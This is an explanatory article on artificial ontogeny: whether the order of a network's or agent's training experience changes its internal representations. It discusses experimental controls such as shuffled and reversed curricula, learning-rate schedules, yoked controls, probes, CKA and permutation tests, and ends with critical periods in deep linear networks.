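# Artificial ontogeny: whether the order of an AI agent's experience changes what it learns

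## What a developmental history for an artificial agent is

In biology, ontogeny is the development of an individual over its lifetime, as opposed to the evolution of its species. In artificial ontogeny, a researcher gives an artificial agent, such as a simulated robot or an image classifier, a planned developmental history, so that its experience, senses, body or goals arrive in stages instead of all at once. The history covers everything the agent received, the order it came in, and the learning settings used. The research question is whether such a history changes the agent's final internal state or only how fast the agent reaches it.

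Two neural networks could train on the same million examples in different orders, get the same test score, and still work differently inside, because there is usually more than one way to get the right answers. For example, one network might recognise elephants by their outline and the other by their wrinkled grey skin. Nobody would notice the difference on ordinary photographs, but it would show up on odd pictures, such as the outline of an aeroplane filled in with elephant skin.

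Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested networks on pictures of this kind. Two of their networks scored similarly on ordinary images (63 and 65 percent correct). On the odd pictures, shape accounted for 34 percent of the first network's choices between shape and texture and 70 percent of the second's. Similar scores can therefore hide a large difference in how networks classify images. But these two networks had trained on different images, since the first saw sharp images throughout and the second saw images that began blurred and washed out and slowly cleared. It is harder to establish whether order alone can produce such a difference.

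### How a network learns

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome on. Training adjusts the weights. For each example, or small batch of examples, a program computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output is. It then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way. This is gradient descent, and one step of it is:

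new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weights, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. The weights start at random values, and the examples normally come in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so a researcher can keep the same seed to repeat a run or change it to get different random choices.

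The order of training examples affects what a model learns because each gradient depends on the current weights. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and it trains on two examples, one that pulls the weight towards 4 and one that pulls it towards 0. Each step covers half the remaining distance. If the example that pulls towards 4 comes first, the weight moves to 2 and then back to 1. If it comes second, the weight stays at 0 and then moves to 2, so the same two examples produce a different model.

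The difference disappears if training keeps cycling through both examples while the learning rate shrinks slowly towards zero. Both orders then settle at 2, the value with the lowest average loss. But the loss in this toy model has only one low point, whereas a deep network's loss has many, and early examples might determine which one training reaches. Much of the disagreement about developmental histories is about how closely real networks behave like this toy model.

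To judge whether two networks are the same inside, researchers compare their representations, the patterns of internal activity by which a network encodes its inputs. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write the representation of an input x as z = f(x), where f is a function whose weights minimise the average loss over some distribution of data. This definition does not include the order of the data, but it describes an ideal end point, and an actual training run stops at one particular set of weights. If those weights vary with the order of experience even when the total experience is the same, the training shows path dependence.

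### Two meanings of the term

The term "artificial ontogeny" comes from evolutionary robotics, where researchers breed simulated robots over many generations. In the early 2000s, Bongard and Pfeifer's *Evolving Complete Agents using Artificial Ontogeny* used it to name a system that grows an agent's body and nervous system together from a genotype. The genotype was a string of numbers between 0 and 1, initially 100 of them, which a program read as genes. Each gene released one of 24 simulated chemicals, depending on the local concentration of a chemical that regulated it.

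Growth began with a single sphere. Two of the chemicals controlled whether a sphere swelled, and a sphere that had doubled its radius split in two. Seventeen more edited the small neural network inside the spheres, for instance by duplicating a neuron or strengthening a connection. The remaining five only switched genes on and off. After 300 time steps, growth stopped, the neural network started running, and the agent had 1,000 steps to travel as far as it could towards a target. The distance it travelled, averaged over ten trials, determined which genotypes bred.

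Experience plays no part in this kind of ontogeny, since the agent's body and connections were complete before it first moved. Among the mutations that improved an agent, those that took effect early in growth had more variable consequences for body and behaviour than those that took effect late. This finding concerns the timing of genetic effects, not the order of the agent's experiences. The line of work is still active, and *Machine Zygote* (2026) adds inheritance from two parents and measures each newborn agent before any learning.

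The other meaning, the one that raises the question of order, is staged learning over a single agent's lifetime. A design can include both growth of the network and learning on it, which are separate processes. Alicea, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Embodied Learning Using Developmental Braitenberg Vehicles*, propose such a design for a very simple vehicle whose sensors connect to its motors through a small network. An early phase adds neurons and connections. In a later phase, learning changes the connection strengths while the wiring stays mostly unchanged. They argue that each added neuron limits how the network can be wired afterwards. This means the network's growth is path-dependent, but it doesn't show that learning is too.

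The idea of raising a machine predates the term "artificial ontogeny". In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of simulating an adult mind directly. He attributed the adult mind to its initial state, its education, and its other experience. He hoped the initial state would be simple, like a new notebook with little mechanism and many blank pages. Finding a good one would take trial and error, which meant teaching one child machine, seeing how well it learned, and then trying another. He was unsure whether machines should start with chess or be given good sense organs and a teacher who would point at things and name them in English. He thought people should try both.

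Developmental robotics took up that programme around 2000. The field aims to build robots that acquire skills over their lifetimes, including skills their engineers did not specify, through their own exploration and with help from people. It follows a single robot, whereas evolutionary robotics works on populations over generations. It also uses robots to test theories about children. A recent survey, *Physical AI* (2026), treats infant development as a source of mechanisms, such as self-calibration and the reuse of skills, rather than as a timetable for robots to follow. An artificial agent's developmental history can therefore have stages that differ from those of human development.

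### What can be staged

Data is the most familiar thing to stage. A curriculum is a deliberate order of training material, usually from simple to complex. *BabyTheorist* (2026), for example, is a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules behind transformations that it only observes. A program built from elementary operations generates each transformation. Later levels favour longer programs but still include short ones, and levels 2, 4 and 6 each add a new elementary operation, so that recombining old rules is no longer enough. Curricula do not help automatically. *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (Parisi, Kemker and colleagues, 2018), reviewing earlier work, notes that the benefit is very sensitive to how training moves from task to task, and that the method assumes a single scale of task difficulty.

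An experimenter can also keep the same set of images and change how clearly the network sees them as training proceeds. Lu and colleagues used decades of measurements on people to work out how acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision mature between birth and the age of 25. They then matched that course to a training run, with each epoch standing for two months of life in the version they studied most closely. Early images were blurred, with weak colour and the fainter contrasts missing. All testing used sharp images. Contrast mattered most. Staging it alone brought the share of shape-based choices to 73 percent, while staging acuity alone gave 41 percent, though each figure comes from a single trained network. Another network, trained on the same settings of blur, contrast and colour in shuffled order, relied on shape less than the one trained in chronological order, mainly in the middle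 and later parts of training. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also stages colour and acuity, and adds scenes that change smoothly over short stretches of time. These features of infant vision go beyond what earlier networks got from infants' head-camera video.

Changing an agent's body in stages is mostly done in simulation. Naya-Varela, Faina and Duro (2020), in *An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers*, taught a four-legged robot to walk while its legs grew from 10 to 17.5 centimetres. They trained its neural networks by evolutionary search, without gradient descent. Robots that stopped growing at generation 60 of 300 ended up walking about 50 percent further than robots that had long legs from the start. Growth until generation 80 or 100 also beat the fixed body at the usual 5 percent significance level, but growth until 20, 40 or 120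 did not. Testing six growth rates calls for a stricter threshold, and if the 5 percent is divided by six, only the result for generation 60 remains significant. The experiment therefore supports a benefit from growth at one well-chosen speed, which is a much weaker claim than a benefit from growth in general. Earlier studies of growing robots also had mixed results, and in some cases growth did worse than a fixed body.

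Rewards can also come in stages. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards for its actions. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) gives a simple schedule for a simulated warehouse. At first the agent earns a reward only for delivering a requested shelf, then for delivering and returning it, and finally for picking it up as well.

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let an evolutionary search write the schedule. The agents moved through small grid worlds with keys and locked doors, and their reward was:

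task reward + 0.003 × (a × agency + n × novelty + r × reactivity)

Agency rewards any action that changes the agent's own state, novelty gives a larger reward for places the agent has seldom visited, and reactivity rewards being near the goal. Their multipliers, a, n and r, change during training. In the paper's reading of developmental psychology, human motivation moves from agency to novelty to reactivity. The search was not biased toward that order and did not produce it, since novelty dominated early training in both tasks. On one task, the best schedule raised the average score from 0.67, with the task reward alone, to 0.74. But a staged reward can evidently also do harm. On the other task, two of the four search methods produced schedules that left the agent with a score of zero in seven out of ten runs.

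Learning rates are a less obvious candidate. Biologists call an early window of development a critical period if missing or distorted experience during it does damage that later experience does not repair. Dupoux and colleagues describe such periods as a learning-rate schedule for specific parts of the brain, each highly plastic at one stage of development and less so afterwards. An engineer could imitate this by giving each layer of a network its own learning rate and lowering the rates at different times. Older work on self-organising maps, networks that learn to place similar inputs close together on a grid, used a cruder schedule that covers the whole map at once. Parisi and colleagues describe a first phase with a high learning rate, which gives the map a rough layout, and a second in which the rate falls and the details settle. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, comes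 closer to separate rates because it makes the weights that mattered for earlier tasks harder to change. Dupoux and colleagues compare it to a critical period.

The last item is replay, which means training again on samples of earlier experience. A network that learns one task after another tends to overwrite the old with the new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Parisi and colleagues describe systems that store past episodes and play them back when no new input is coming in. They also report a comparison of methods for learning one class of object at a time, in which the best system combined this kind of replay with a separate short-term memory. The amount of replay also affects how ordered a history is. Without replay, the stages stay strictly separate, but if the agent keeps sampling evenly from its whole past, later training increasingly resembles training on shuffled data. A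 study may therefore find no effect of order because of its replay setting.

### Stages that nobody imposed

In all these cases an experimenter chooses the stages, but stages can also emerge without being designed. A network trained on ordinary, shuffled data still changes fast at first and slowly later, and Parisi and colleagues cite work in which the first few epochs largely determined how a deep network divides its resources among its layers. Agents rewarded for their own learning progress can also move from easy skills to harder ones without anyone specifying the order.

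Imposed and unprompted stages are easy to confuse. Experimenters can remove an imposed stage or move it to another point in the run, then compare the network with an otherwise identical one to see what the stage contributed. An unprompted stage is a result of the training, so passing through phases that resemble a child's does not show that a childlike schedule would have helped the network. Imposed stages also act on a network that is already changing by itself, so a month of blurred images at the start of training is a different treatment from a month of them halfway through.

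### Three views

Some researchers think that what a network learns first permanently shapes its representations. In their view, later training builds on the early structure without fully replacing it.

On the opposing view, order fades. Given enough training, the data and the objective decide what a network represents, and the route drops out.

Another view is that children experience the world in an order that suits learning, so machines that follow the same order should develop better representations, or at least more humanlike ones.

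## How an experiment separates order from everything else

The three views predict different outcomes for the same experiment. Suppose some networks train on simple material and then complex material, others train on the same material in the opposite order, and all of them finish with identical further training. If early experience has a lasting effect, the two sets of networks should still differ at the end. If the effect of order fades, they should differ no more than networks that started from different random seeds. If the human sequence is a good curriculum, the networks that began with simple material should also do better than networks trained on all the material mixed together.

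Reversing the order of training usually changes other things too, such as how recently a network was trained on each kind of material and how large its learning steps were at the time. A good experiment holds these fixed or measures them separately.

### The model experiment

In this illustration, the simple material, A, is 500,000 photographs of single objects on plain backgrounds, and the complex material, B, is 500,000 photographs of the same kinds of object in cluttered rooms and streets. The networks learn to name the object. They train on each photograph once, in batches of 100, so each material lasts for 5,000 weight updates.

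| Group | Updates 1 to 5,000 | Updates 5,001 to 10,000 | Updates 10,001 to 12,000 (common final phase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-then-B | A | B | new photographs, A and B mixed |
| B-then-A | B | A | new photographs, A and B mixed |
| Shuffled | A and B mixed | A and B mixed | new photographs, A and B mixed |

Every group uses the same ten seeds, so each A-then-B network has a counterpart in each of the other two groups that started with the same weights. All 30 networks train on the same number of examples and receive the same number of updates. In the final phase, they also receive the same batches in the same order.

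Researchers need the shuffled group to tell whether A-then-B helps or B-then-A hurts, since either could make A-then-B score higher. In *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023), for example, language models trained on texts from simple to complex did better than models trained in the reverse order, but not significantly better than models trained on randomly sampled texts. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) uses the same three orders to fine-tune language models on mathematical reasoning, with the data, objective and training budget fixed.

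The reversed group tests whether the direction of the sorting matters. Sorting also puts similar examples next to each other, and a network may respond to this grouping whichever way the sequence runs. The reversed order has the same grouping, so a difference between the two sorted groups must come from the direction. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), one curriculum sorted a fixed sample of text by a measure of verb variation, and reversing the order lost much of the gain in accuracy.

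The shuffled group also differs from the staged groups in that its batches contain both materials, while theirs contain only one. An experimenter can check whether this matters by shuffling whole batches instead of single photographs, or by alternating between A and B in blocks of various lengths. Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, used this approach to train a 7-billion-parameter language model on problems written in two versions with incompatible conventions. The ten arrangements ranged from thoroughly mixing the versions to finishing one before starting the other. Keeping each batch to one version made little difference in itself, about 3 percent of the range of results across the arrangements.

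### Content and recency

All three groups get the same million photographs before the final phase, so a difference between them can't come from content. Many published comparisons don't keep content the same, including the previous section's comparison of networks given blurred or sharp images early in training.

Recency is harder to control for. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to fit the current training data, so a B-then-A network will tend to do well on plain backgrounds just after its second stage. That advantage comes from its most recent training rather than from any lasting effect of the first stage. Testing on A and B separately shows the bias, and the common final phase reduces it by giving all groups the same recent experience.

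In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) show that a common final phase can weaken the trace of training order without removing it. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with made-up ones and fine-tuned a small language model on facts about these people in six successive stages. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell people from the first stage apart from people from the last. The probe was right more than 90 percent of the time on people it had not trained on. After the model trained for 30 more epochs on all six sets mixed together, a newly trained probe was still right about 63 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50. For a model trained on mixed data from the start, probe accuracy was 50 percent.

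Most of the decline came in the first few epochs of mixed training, after which accuracy stayed nearly flat. Measuring the groups at several points in the final phase helps because a difference that keeps shrinking would probably vanish with more training, while one that levels off is better evidence of a lasting effect. The effect here is modest. The model's activity still carries information about when it learned something, but this does not show that early material shaped how the model represents everything it learned later.

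Krasheninnikov and colleagues also repeated one of the six stages as a seventh. The activity for that stage's people moved to the "most recent" end of the range, so the probe's reading depends mainly on the latest exposure, not the first. But recency can't be the full explanation, because the probe still worked after the mixed phase, when all six sets were equally recent. They also replicated the effect when the model saw each example only once. Repetition otherwise complicates this kind of experiment, because a staged group gets its repeats close together while a shuffled group gets them spread out.

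Some traces of recent training are stored outside a network's weights. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activity with running averages from recent training, and those averages carry over into testing. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026), a survey of how training depends on its own past, treats the averages as a separate kind of memory that an experimenter can reset. In the model experiment, all 30 networks should have their averages recomputed on the same mixed photographs before anyone compares the networks.

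### Learning rates and the optimizer

Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go, so early examples get larger steps than late ones. This alone can reverse the result of an experiment on order. In the one-weight model from the previous section, every step covered half the remaining distance, and the later example had more influence. If the first step still covers half the distance but the second covers only a tenth, the earlier example has more influence. When the pull towards 4 comes first, the weight goes from 0 to 2, and the pull towards 0 then brings it back only to 1.8. When the pull towards 4 comes second, the weight stays at 0 and then reaches only 0.4.

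Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, describe the learning rate as a hidden importance weight on each example. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models on 30 billion tokens (word fragments), either in random order or sorted from low to high quality. At a constant learning rate, models trained in the sorted order clearly did better. This advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower value, because the best text then arrived when the model's updates were smallest.

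The learning rate schedule can even reverse which of two orders works better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) took a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and continued training it for another 21 billion, with a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this period, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end. When the learning rate stayed constant, saving it for the end gave the lower loss. The reversal appeared in two kinds of model and with several amounts of mathematics. The four-way comparison in *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) had a similar result. Raising the share of curated text in the last 10 percent of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed high until then,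 but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling throughout.

Chen found that the schedule can also make an effect of order seem to disappear. Across the eight most mixed arrangements, the share of answers that the model wrote in one of the two conventions varied by 22 percentage points at a constant learning rate and by 4 under a decaying one. The fully separated arrangement gave nearly the same result under both schedules. Under the decaying rate, that result was unlike any other, but at a constant rate the arrangement with the longest alternating blocks came closer to it and further from the other eight. The experiment used one main model, and a second model reproduced only some of the results, but it suggests that studies may disagree about order because they used different schedules.

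No learning-rate schedule is neutral, since a constant rate favours late material and a falling rate favours early material. The best control is to run every order under both. As a compromise, Luo and colleagues suggest keeping the rate constant and averaging the weights from the last few checkpoints. Averaging smooths out noise, as a falling rate does, without shrinking the steps on late examples. To see which part of a run had most influence, an experimenter can use a diagnostic from *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), which runs the finished model on each segment of its training data and plots the loss. Under some schedules the loss is lowest on material seen well before the end of training, so the model does not always fit the last material best.

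The learning-rate schedule also affects the shared final phase. If the rate has already fallen almost to zero by update 10,000, differences between the agents will survive that phase simply because the updates are too small to remove them.

The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into steps, has a memory too. Instead of using only the current gradient, common optimizers keep a running average in which the weight of each past gradient shrinks by a factor β at every step. The number of steps it takes to lose half its influence is:

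half-life = log 0.5 / log β

This gives about 7 steps for β = 0.9 and 693 steps for β = 0.999. With β = 0.999, a network that moves from A to B spends a noticeable part of its B stage with step sizes that still depend on A. Either all groups should keep these averages at each change of stage or all should reset them, and ideally the experiment would be run both ways.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose a procedure called branch-and-hold for isolating one such factor at a time. The experimenter trains a network up to a chosen point and saves its full state, including the optimizer's averages and the position in the data. Two copies continue from there and differ in a single respect, such as whether the averages are reset. Both receive the same batches and the same random choices for a set number of updates, and then ordinary training resumes. The experimenter compares the copies right after those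 updates and again at the end of training, and repeats the whole procedure with several seeds. Many effects found in the first comparison will have disappeared by the end of training.

### Exposure, simplicity and picking the winner

Equal numbers of examples do not always mean equal training. Complex texts are often longer than simple ones, so a stage with the same number of documents may take far more computation. Curricula also often change how many times a network sees each example. In a common design, training starts with the easiest fraction of the data and gradually adds the rest, so the network sees the easy examples more often than the hard ones. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) separated this effect from the effect of order with a control in which the training set grew at the same pace but the examples entered in random order. On standard sets of small photographs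 with normal training times, this control did as well as the easy-first curriculum or better, so any small benefit came from the growing training set.

Younger children's experience is also simpler, so the effect of a sequence that follows a child's age could come from either age or simplicity. In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues addressed this by repeating their comparison on video they had matched for simplicity across ages.

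The last problem arises after training, when a researcher who has tried many curricula reports the best one. That researcher will usually find an improvement even if order does nothing. If 180 averages vary only by chance, the highest will typically lie about 2.7 standard deviations above their mean. Wu and colleagues tried 180 ways of pacing the training set, each with three orders and three seeds, and many beat the average ordinary run. To make the comparison fair, they trained 540 ordinary networks, split them into 180 groups of three, and took the best group average as their baseline. None of the curricula was significantly better than that baseline. Another solution, which takes less compute, is to choose the curriculum on one set of seeds and test it on new ones.

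### Yoked controls for agents that act

An experimenter can't simply give an acting agent one set of experiences and then another, because the agent's behaviour determines part of what it experiences. Suppose one simulated robot starts with short legs that grow, while another has long legs from the start. If the growing robot falls less often, it may collect many more examples of successful walking. A later difference between the two could then come from what they experienced rather than from the growth itself.

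A yoked control separates the effects of acting from the effects of receiving the resulting experience. The term comes from animal experiments in which one animal's actions determine what both animals receive. For artificial agents, the experimenter records all of the active agent's perceptions, actions and rewards, and gives the recording to a second learner with the same starting weights. The second learner has the same experience in the same order but chooses none of it. If it ends up with the same representations as the active agent, the recorded experience was enough to produce them.

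The experimenter can then add a third learner that receives the recording in shuffled order. Both passive learners receive the same content, so comparing them shows the effect of order. The shuffling has to keep each step intact, so that an action stays with its result, and for agents with memory it has to keep whole episodes intact.

One weakness of yoking is that the active agent can try out what it has just learned and correct its mistakes, while the passive learner gets a recording of the active agent's mistakes rather than its own. Many reinforcement learning methods also become unreliable when they learn from behaviour unlike their own. A passive learner may therefore do badly because of its learning method, so its poor performance doesn't prove that representations depend on acting. Comparing representations after both learners have trained on a common set of inputs helps somewhat,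 because the passive learner no longer has to control anything.

### Scores and probes

The experiment ends with 30 networks to compare. Test scores are the easiest measure, but they depend only on outputs, and very different internal activity can produce the same outputs. For example, doubling one neuron's activity and halving all its outgoing weights would change the network's representation without changing its answer to any input.

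Scores can also hide differences in behaviour. Across twelve of Chen's arrangements, the sum of the model's accuracy under the two conventions stayed constant to within about 10 percent, while the share of answers in one convention ranged from 4 to 87 percent. A benchmark would have shown almost no effect of order if it accepted both conventions, but a large effect if it accepted only one.

A linear probe measures how easily a feature, such as the shape of an object, can be read from a layer of the network. An experimenter freezes the network, records the layer's activity on labelled images, trains the probe on most of the recordings, and tests its accuracy on the rest. Probes need controls too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked that their probes' accuracy fell to 50 percent when they shuffled the labels, and also when they used activity from a model without the fine-tuning.

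A probe's main limitation is that it can detect a feature that has no effect on what the network does. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the trace of training order may survive mixed training because gradient descent does not push the network to remove a distinction that does no harm. A probe also finds only the feature it was trained to find, so two networks could match on every probe and still differ in a feature nobody tested.

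### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole representations without requiring anyone to name a feature first. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced it for neural networks. The experimenter shows the same test images to two networks and records the activity in two matrices, X and Y, with one row per image and one column per neuron. Subtracting each column's mean centres them. The linear version of CKA is then:

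CKA(X, Y) = ‖Yᵀ X‖² / (‖Xᵀ X‖ × ‖Yᵀ Y‖)

Here ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that it is the cosine of the angle between two tables, one for each network, which list how similar that network's responses are for every pair of inputs. Two networks score 1 if they arrange the images the same way, even if no single neuron in one matches a neuron in the other.

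A small example shows what the score means. Two networks process the same three images. Network X has one neuron, with activity (1, 0, −1) across the images. Network Y has two neurons, one with the same activity as X's and one with activity (1, −2, 1)/√3.

- Yᵀ X has the entries 2 and 0, so its squared norm is 4.
- Xᵀ X is the single number 2, so its norm is 2.
- Yᵀ Y has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √8, or about 2.83.
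- CKA is 4 / (2 × 2.83), or 0.71.

Both networks encode the first feature perfectly, so a probe for it would make no errors on either. Their CKA is 0.71 rather than 1 because Y also encodes something else. X places the three images along a line, with the second halfway between the other two, while Y places them at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The score therefore doesn't mean that one network has lost 29 percent of what the other encodes.

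The score also depends on how strongly each feature drives the activity. If Y's second neuron were three times as active, CKA would drop to 0.11. If it were a third as active, CKA would be 0.99, and the two networks would look almost identical even though Y has a feature that X lacks. The size of the activity need not matter to the network, because the next layer's weights can compensate. A copy of Y with its second neuron three times as active, and the next layer's weights on that neuron divided by three, would give exactly the same outputs as Y, but the CKA between them would be only 0.78. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) states the general rule that CKA ignores rotations of the activity and uniform changes of scale, but not other linear transformations, such as stretching one neuron.

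*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) makes similar criticisms. It requires a measure to report little difference between networks that differ only in their seed, and a large difference when someone deletes parts of a representation that the network needs. CKA failed the second requirement because its score changed too little after deleting enough of the main directions of activity to hurt accuracy. A rival measure, PWCCA, failed the first. In the model experiment, a measure that misses important changes could hide an effect of order, and one that reacts strongly to seeds could make that effect hard to detect.

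CKA is also biased upwards when there are few test images. With many more neurons than images, almost any network will place all the images about equally far apart, so any two networks look similar. For purely random activity, the expected score is roughly p/(p + n), where p is the number of neurons and n the number of images. Two such networks with 512 neurons each would score about 0.84 on 100 images and about 0.05 on 10,000, despite having nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) deals with this bias, and unbiased versions of CKA exist. A raw CKA of 0.84 means little without the number of images and neurons.

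More recently, researchers have begun testing similarity measures before relying on them. The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) tests them on networks whose predictions differ and on networks that differ by design. The model experiment can include a similar check by adding a group that trains only on A. If CKA can't distinguish that group from the others, it can't be expected to detect a subtler effect of order. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis call similarity scores descriptive, not causal. Representations can change a great deal while accuracy stays the same, so a low score does not show that anything important changed or what caused the change.

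### Interventions and weight space

Interventions test whether the network uses a feature. Suppose a probe finds that shape lies along a certain direction in the activity. The experimenter removes that direction with

new activity = h − (h · v) v

where h is the activity, v is the direction with length 1, and h · v measures how much of h lies along it. The network then finishes processing the image. If accuracy falls by 20 points in the A-then-B group and by 2 in the B-then-A group, to invent some numbers, the groups rely on shape to different degrees, even if probes read it equally well from both.

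Removing a direction can produce activity that the network never encounters normally, so errors may come from the disruption rather than the missing feature. Removing a random direction of similar size is a useful control for this. Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that the feature was unused, because other parts of the network may carry a copy.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes a related method that compares two networks directly. It uses a least-squares match, a linear map that converts one network's activity into the best approximation of the other's. An experimenter can feed the converted activity into the second network's remaining layers and check whether that network still identifies objects correctly. If it does, the second network can use the first one's representation, although the two may normally rely on different parts of it.

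The last measure ignores activity and looks at the weights. Take two trained networks with weights w₁ and w₂, and build a series of networks between them:

w(t) = (1 − t) w₁ + t w₂, for t from 0 to 1

The experimenter measures the loss at points along a straight line between the weights of the two networks. If the loss stays low all the way, the networks lie in the same low-loss region. A large rise in loss, called a barrier, suggests that the order of training led them to separate regions. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend this kind of test, including tests along curved paths, to show the effect of the training route.

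A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network might have two neurons, one active when the input x is positive and the other when it is negative, and output their sum, which is the absolute value of x. Swapping the neurons gives a second network that does the same thing. But the input weights are (1, −1) in one network and (−1, 1) in the other, so the network halfway between them has weights (0, 0) and always outputs zero. The loss therefore rises sharply along the path between them. Researchers try to avoid this by lining up matching neurons before they draw the path. Mismatched neurons are less of a problem in the model experiment because counterparts begin from the same weights, but their neurons can still take on different roles. Even without a barrier between them, networks in the same low-loss region can treat unusual images differently.

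### Comparing groups with seeds

Two networks with different seeds will never be identical, even if they come from the same group, so a difference between networks from different groups is not enough to show that order matters. If order matters, networks from different groups should be less alike than networks from the same group.

An experimenter can compute CKA for every pair of the 20 networks in the A-then-B and B-then-A groups. There are 45 pairs within each group and 100 across the groups. Ten of the pairs across groups share a seed, and their identical starting weights might make them more alike, so it is best to leave them out, which leaves 90 pairs within groups and 90 across. If the average CKA were 0.91 within groups and 0.87 across them (numbers invented for illustration), the gap would be 0.04.

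A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce such a gap. If order made no difference, the labels "A-then-B" and "B-then-A" would be arbitrary and could be swapped between the two networks that share a seed. With ten seeds there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to swap or not swap, and the experimenter computes the gap for each. Suppose 12 of these labellings, including the real one, give a gap of 0.04 or more. The p-value is then 12/1,024, or about 0.012, so a gap this large would be rare if order did not matter.

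The 180 pairs are not independent measurements, since each network appears in 18 of them. The permutation test accounts for this by relabelling whole networks. Swapping every label at once gives the same gap as the original labelling, so at least two labellings always tie for the largest gap. With three seeds there are only eight labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. The test needs at least six seeds to reach the usual 5 percent level when comparing two groups. Sheybani and colleagues used three seeds per condition. Chen did too, but could pool the seeds from many arrangements.

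The gap also measures the size of the effect. In the invented example, changing the seed lowers CKA from 1 to 0.91, and changing the order as well lowers it by another 0.04, so order has an effect, but a smaller one than the random starting point. The two within-group averages should also be reported separately. If A-then-B networks resemble one another much more closely than B-then-A networks do, order has affected how consistent training is, which is a different result from the two groups learning different representations.

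### What a null result needs

Suppose instead that the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.4. This doesn't show that order has no effect, because a small or noisy experiment would often give the same result even if order had an effect. To support the view that the effect of order fades, the experimenter has to show that any remaining effect is too small to matter. The experimenter has to set the limit for "too small", called the equivalence margin, before seeing the data.

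If the margin were 0.01, a measured gap of 0.003 with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.008 would support equivalence, because the whole interval lies within the margin. The same gap with an interval from −0.02 to 0.026 would be inconclusive. The experimenter can sensibly base the margin on the group that trained only on A. If that group's gap from the others is 0.10, for instance, the experimenter could decide in advance to ignore gaps smaller than a tenth of that.

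Chen's null result illustrates the problem. Under the decaying learning rate, and excluding the fully separated arrangement, the arrangements differed from each other no more than seeds did. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of total variation that lies between arrangements rather than between seeds, was −0.076, effectively zero, with an interval from −0.409 to 0.166. Arrangement could still account for about a sixth of the variation, and Chen explicitly declines to conclude that order does not matter under decay.

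A null result also applies only to what the experimenter measured. Chen tracked a single aspect of behaviour and notes that order might have affected others. If the model experiment found equivalent CKA after a final phase of 2,000 updates of common training at one learning rate, the two groups could still differ in a weak feature that barely affects CKA, or could have differed after a shorter final phase.

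## The view that early experience leaves a lasting mark

Early experience can leave a permanent mark inside a network even if later training corrects every error it caused. The clearest demonstration comes from *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023), which uses networks with two pathways that receive the same input and add their outputs, much as two eyes both contribute to vision. These networks lack the usual non-linear functions between layers, so a short equation can describe how they learn.

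### Two pathways and one target

Suppose the network has a single relationship to learn, with a correct strength of 1. Each pathway has two layers with one weight each, p and q, so the pathway's strength is s = p × q. If the two pathways have strengths s₁ and s₂, the remaining error is 1 − s₁ − s₂. With very small steps, gradient descent changes p at a rate of q times the error, and q at a rate of p times the error. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength of each pathway follows this rule:

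rate of change of s = 2 × s × (1 − s₁ − s₂)

A strong pathway therefore grows faster than a weak one in absolute terms. Both are trained on the same error, so at any moment they grow by the same percentage, and the ratio between their strengths stays fixed.

If both pathways start at 0.01, they end at 0.5 each. Suppose instead that an experimenter blocks pathway 2 from the start, so that its weights can't change, and unblocks it once pathway 1 has reached 0.9. The total still has to grow from 0.91 to 1, and both pathways grow by the same percentage, so they end near 0.989 and 0.011. More training won't change this, because the error and the gradient are now zero.

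A shorter block leaves a milder imbalance. If pathway 2 opens when pathway 1 has reached 0.05, the pathways end at about 0.83 and 0.17. A late block has much less effect. If both pathways have already reached 0.45 when the block begins, pathway 1 can only take up the remaining 0.1, and they end at 0.55 and 0.45. A block that begins after learning has finished has no effect.

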